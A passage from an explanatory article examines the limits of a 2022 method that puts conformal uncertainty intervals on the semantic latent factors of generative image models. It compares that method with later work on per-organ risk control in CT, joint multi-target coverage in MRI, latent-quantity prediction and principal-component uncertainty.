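The team also ran no study with human viewers. Nadis writes in MIT's account of the work that the researchers found a way to display uncertainty that "the average person could grasp". That is plausible for a pair of faces with and without glasses, but the team didn't test what viewers conclude from the pairs, or whether they understand that the two images are ends of a range and not the only two possibilities. The experiments don't include medical images, the paper's motivating example, though Nadis reports that the team had begun working with a radiologist on pneumonia.

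Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps with the released code. In April 2026, more than three years after the conference, the project's code page, *CLASP* ("Conformalizing the LAtent SPace"), still listed the training code, demos and pretrained models for faces, CLEVR and cars as "coming soon". To check the 0.085 or measure the coverage for glasses, outsiders would first have to write the training code and train an encoder, without knowing which coordinates the original mask kept.

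## What the guarantee leaves out and how later methods respond

The formula in the 2022 paper limits only the expected share of semantic factors that the intervals miss. With alpha at 0.1, the intervals could miss a tenth of the factors in every image and still meet this limit. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the abstract, which describes the intervals as "guaranteed to contain the true semantic factors".

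The formula's guarantee is about latent coordinates, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues train intervals only for those they consider disentangled. They leave the rest at the encoder's best guess, so the true face can differ from every image in the range the method produces, even if all the trained intervals contain their true values. In MIT's January 2023 account, Nadis goes further than both the formula and the abstract, describing a probabilistic guarantee that "the true depiction lies somewhere within that range" of images.

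### Averages over factors and images

Suppose a code has ten factors, one of which shows whether there is a tumour. If the intervals always contain the other nine factors but never the tumour factor, the average coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. But joint coverage, the probability that all ten factors lie inside their intervals at once, is zero.

Joint coverage can be low even if each factor's coverage is high. If each of 20 factors has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all 20 lie inside their intervals in only 12% of images (0.9 to the power of 20). With 200 factors, this happens in fewer than one in a billion images. If instead all the misses fell in the same 10% of images, the other 90% would have none. A risk of 0.1 is therefore compatible with any joint coverage from 0 to 90%, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't report the joint coverage of their intervals.

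The average over images can also hide failures. If the intervals miss half the factors for a group that makes up a tenth of the faces, and about 5.6% of the factors for everyone else, the overall risk is still 0.1.

Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025) found this kind of imbalance in abdominal CT scans (*Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*). They put an interval around every pixel and allowed up to 10% of the intervals to miss the true value. The calibrated intervals met this target overall because excess coverage of the background, which is easy to reconstruct, offset insufficient coverage of the organs.

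Their remedy uses a segmentation model to label each pixel as liver, spleen, pancreas and so on, then gives each organ its own margin. In one version the guarantee still averages over the whole scan, and in a stricter version the 10% limit applies to each organ separately. The table gives the average interval width as a percentage of the full brightness range, for two tasks and two public scan datasets.

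| Task and collection | One margin for all pixels | Margin per organ, average risk | Margin per organ, risk limited in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal, TotalSegmentator | 11.60 | 8.72 | 11.84 |
| Noise removal, FLARE23 | 9.16 | 6.36 | 8.06 |
| Reconstruction, TotalSegmentator | 10.43 | 8.95 | 12.43 |
| Reconstruction, FLARE23 | 6.19 | 6.18 | 7.72 |

Limiting the risk in each organ made the intervals 25% to 39% wider than those of the averaged version with the same kind of margins. Compared with intervals that use a single margin for all pixels, they ranged from 12% narrower to 25% wider. Some of the extra width is probably avoidable, because the strict version starts from the averaged version's margins and can only widen them. The background therefore keeps wider margins than it needs, and the overall risk drops below 6%.

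The semantic intervals could use the same idea, with a separate lambda for each factor. The user would have to divide delta among the factors, but this adds little to the margin when calibration images are easy to generate. With 200 factors and 5,000 images, the simple Hoeffding margin rises from 0.015 to 0.028. Some factors would get wider intervals and others narrower ones. If crossed quantiles made it impossible to cover a factor often enough, its calibration would fail and the user would see the problem, which goes unnoticed when coverage is averaged over factors.

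A limit for each organ is still an average over that organ's pixels, so the intervals could miss a small lesion in the liver every time. Someone who needs several answers to be right at once needs joint coverage, which Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) guarantee in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*. They use one set of images to learn how large each target's errors usually are, then score each calibration image by the highest percentile among its targets' errors. An image whose five errors fall at the 20th, 40th, 60th, 70th and 95th percentiles scores 95. If about 90% of the calibration images score 97 or less, every interval extends to the 97th percentile of its own target's errors.

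Wen and colleagues tried this on knee MRI scans with only an eighth of the usual measurements. The five targets were the probabilities that an image classifier would assign to five different abnormalities from the full scan. Over 10,000 random splits of the data, all five intervals contained their targets in 90.0% of cases, against a goal of 90%. An older method that treats the targets as independent reached 93.4%, so its intervals were more conservative than necessary. The newer method's guarantee averages over calibration sets, as in basic conformal prediction, so it has no delta.

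Five targets are far fewer than the hundreds of factors in a face. Risk-controlling prediction sets could in principle give joint coverage for all of these factors too, by counting an image as a complete failure if any factor falls outside its interval. That loss still shrinks as lambda grows, so the proof would still apply. But if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, 200 factors would need intervals about twice as wide as those that cover each factor 90% of the time. Crossed quantiles would also be a much bigger problem, since a single factor that no lambda can cover makes the whole image a failure.

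### When the true answer is a code

For a photograph, the true value of a factor is only the number that GAN inversion found. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that different codes can produce the same image. Another inversion of the same photograph might therefore have returned different "true" values.

The problem is more serious when the generator can't produce a feature at all. Suppose a generator has learned only from healthy knees, and inversion looks for the code that best matches a scan with a tumour. The result may be a healthy knee. The intervals could contain every coordinate of that code, giving a loss of zero, even though no image generated from codes within them shows the tumour. In *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*, Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection. They argue that moving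 to the latent space loses part of the image without accounting for it, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee still holds for the codes, but it no longer ensures much about the image.

Another problem is that calibrating on photographs and generated images together gives a guarantee only for new images from the same mixture. If half the images are generated with a risk of 0.05 and half are photographs with a risk of 0.15, the average is exactly 0.10. If only a tenth are photographs and the risk on generated images is 0.085, the risk on photographs could be as high as 0.235. The team measured a reassuring risk of 0.096 on photographs, but the mixed calibration doesn't guarantee it. Calibrating on photographs alone would fix this, though only for photographs like those in the calibration set.

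In *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) avoid latent codes by predicting only what a classifier would output on the true image. In their example, the classifier detects a torn meniscus in a knee. They produce 32 plausible reconstructions from one incomplete scan, run the classifier on each, and take quantiles of the 32 outputs to form an interval. They then calibrate the interval on knees for which they have the full scan. The true value is the classifier's output on that scan, so they can compute it directly instead of searching for it.

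In a test with a 95% target, the coverage was very close to 95%. The classifier may still be wrong, and if it misses a tear on the full scan, even a perfect interval will contain its mistaken output. The user also has to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a pair of generated images might reveal an uncertainty nobody thought to ask about.

Wen and colleagues also used the width of the interval to decide when to stop scanning, which let them take far fewer measurements on average. In their 2025 paper, they showed that stopping this way breaks the guarantee. Each round had valid intervals on its own, but the intervals at which the procedure stopped did not reach the intended coverage. Requiring joint coverage across all rounds restored the intended coverage.

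Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) deal with quantities that nobody observes, even for calibration. One example in *Beyond Prediction* is a place's underlying wildfire risk, when the data contain only the number of fires. Their method, LatentCP, first uses conformal prediction to build a set for the number of fires, then keeps every level of risk that has a high enough probability of producing a number in that set.

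Suppose the set runs from 0 to 6 fires and has 95% coverage, and the user wants 90% coverage for the hidden risk. The user then keeps every level of risk that gives at least a 50% chance of 0 to 6 fires. If the fires follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, these are the levels up to an average of about 6.7 fires. The rule works because the true level of risk gives, on average, at most a 5% chance of a number outside the set. Since that chance is never negative, it can exceed 50% in at most 10% of cases.

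This requires a known forward model, which gives the probability of each observation for each hidden value. A generator turns a code into an image, but a real photograph is almost never exactly one of the generator's images. Using a generator as the forward model would therefore require a model of the difference between them, and the guarantee would depend on that model. Zheng and colleagues tested LatentCP on synthetic data and California wildfires, not on images. LatentCP also has to check many candidate values, which would be difficult with thousands of coordinates.

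### Features that may not be separate

Calibration doesn't test whether a latent coordinate controls one feature or several, so an interval with perfect coverage may still combine changes in smile and glasses. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues list the need for a disentangled latent space among the method's limitations. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components*, Nehme, Yair and Michaeli (2023) call this requirement one of the method's main drawbacks, along with the gap between generated and real images.

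More images alone don't solve the problem. Suppose a generator has one coordinate for smiles and another for glasses, and both follow the same bell curve independently. Now replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of 2. The new coordinates also follow independent bell curves with the same spread, but each one changes both smiles and glasses. A second generator could use these coordinates and convert them back before drawing. Because it would make the same faces as the first, equally often, no collection of faces could show which generator has the right coordinates.

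Disentangling a latent space requires something besides the images, such as a suitable network design or human labels. Style space benefits from both, but it has no single channel for age, so the 2022 method can't give one interval for a person's age.

A user could check each pair of images by running attribute classifiers on both. If the pair for glasses also changes the estimated age, the coordinate affects more than glasses. This check would show which intervals to distrust, though it wouldn't restore a guarantee about glasses.

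### Fixed axes and axes that follow the uncertainty

Belhasin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the axes of the latent space describe what varies between images in general, which may not be what is uncertain about one damaged image. They also object that the latent space has a fixed number of dimensions, that it can't be applied to a small patch of the image, and that the size of a set of latent intervals is hard to measure once the generator has turned it into images. Yaniv Romano is an author of both papers, which gives the objections some credibility.

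Their alternative draws many possible restorations of the same damaged image and finds the patterns in which they differ, called principal components. The first is the direction in which the restorations vary most, the second is the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, two neighbouring pixels on the rim of a pair of glasses might have any brightness from 0 to 1 but always match each other. Separate intervals for the two pixels allow every pair of brightness values in a square, although the real possibilities all lie on its diagonal. An interval along the diagonal covers all of them, and the interval at right angles to it can have almost zero width.

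On small patches of faces, this made the intervals about 10 times smaller than pixel intervals for super-resolution and inpainting, and about 100 times smaller for adding colour to black-and-white pictures. Size here is the geometric mean of the interval widths. Belhasin and colleagues considered a comparison with the latent intervals impossible, so these figures don't show that components work better than semantic factors.

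The method also avoids inversion, because its true answer is the undamaged image itself. When it uses only a few components, it also guarantees a limit on how much of the true image they fail to reproduce. But its coverage guarantee is still an average, with each component weighted by how much the restorations vary along it. At an alpha of 0.1, a component with 60% of the weight in every image can fall outside its interval in at most one image in six. Minor components that together have less than 10% of the weight could fall outside their intervals in every image.

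Drawing many restorations is slow, so Nehme and colleagues train a network to predict the components directly from the errors of an ordinary restoration program. The network needs one pass per image, while the diffusion-based methods they compared it with need thousands. For a face with the mouth covered, moving along one predicted component opens or closes the mouth. In pictures of cells, some components add or remove whole cells. The method has no coverage guarantee because it has no calibration step, though they suggest setting aside data to add one.

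Components work poorly when the damage is severe. The first five reduced the size of the remaining error by only about 1% for noisy faces shrunk by a factor of 8, compared with 16% for faces with the mouth covered. The components were also unstable. Those the network predicted were typically almost at right angles to those computed from other methods' restorations, probably because many directions were about equally uncertain.

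Semantic factors have an advantage over principal components here because a coordinate for glasses means the same thing for every face, so one can measure how often its interval is right and calibrate it separately. The first principal component may be the mouth in one image and a shadow in the next, so a guarantee about "the first component" doesn't tell a doctor much. Components are better for exploring what is uncertain about one moderately damaged image, but a named feature is more useful for a question that comes up in every image, provided the generator really has a coordinate for it. Nehme and colleagues suggest that their method could also work in a latent space, which might keep the images realistic as one moves along a component.

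### Hospitals and surveillance cameras

The uses that the 2022 team had in mind require guarantees for specific, named features. Sankaranarayanan told Nadis that someone reconstructing a blurred chest X-ray wants the true image to lie within the range, "so you are not missing anything critical", such as signs of lung cancer or pneumonia. A guarantee that averages over factors can't ensure this. The method would need a generator with a separate coordinate for each disease, reliable codes for real X-rays, and a limit on the risk for each coordinate. In 2024, Wen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no such generator for MRI. They also noted that coverage generally can't be guaranteed for one particular input, so even a well-calibrated interval for pneumonia would have guaranteed coverage only on average across patients.

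Sankaranarayanan also suggested sharpening pictures from surveillance cameras, which could help identify a guilty person or clear an innocent one. The calibration images would have to resemble the camera's footage, and portraits shrunk by a computer are a poor substitute for footage of a dark street. Joint coverage matters even more here. If investigators ruled out any suspect who had a feature outside its interval, then with 20 independent factors and 90% coverage for each, they would have an 88% chance of ruling out the person in the picture.
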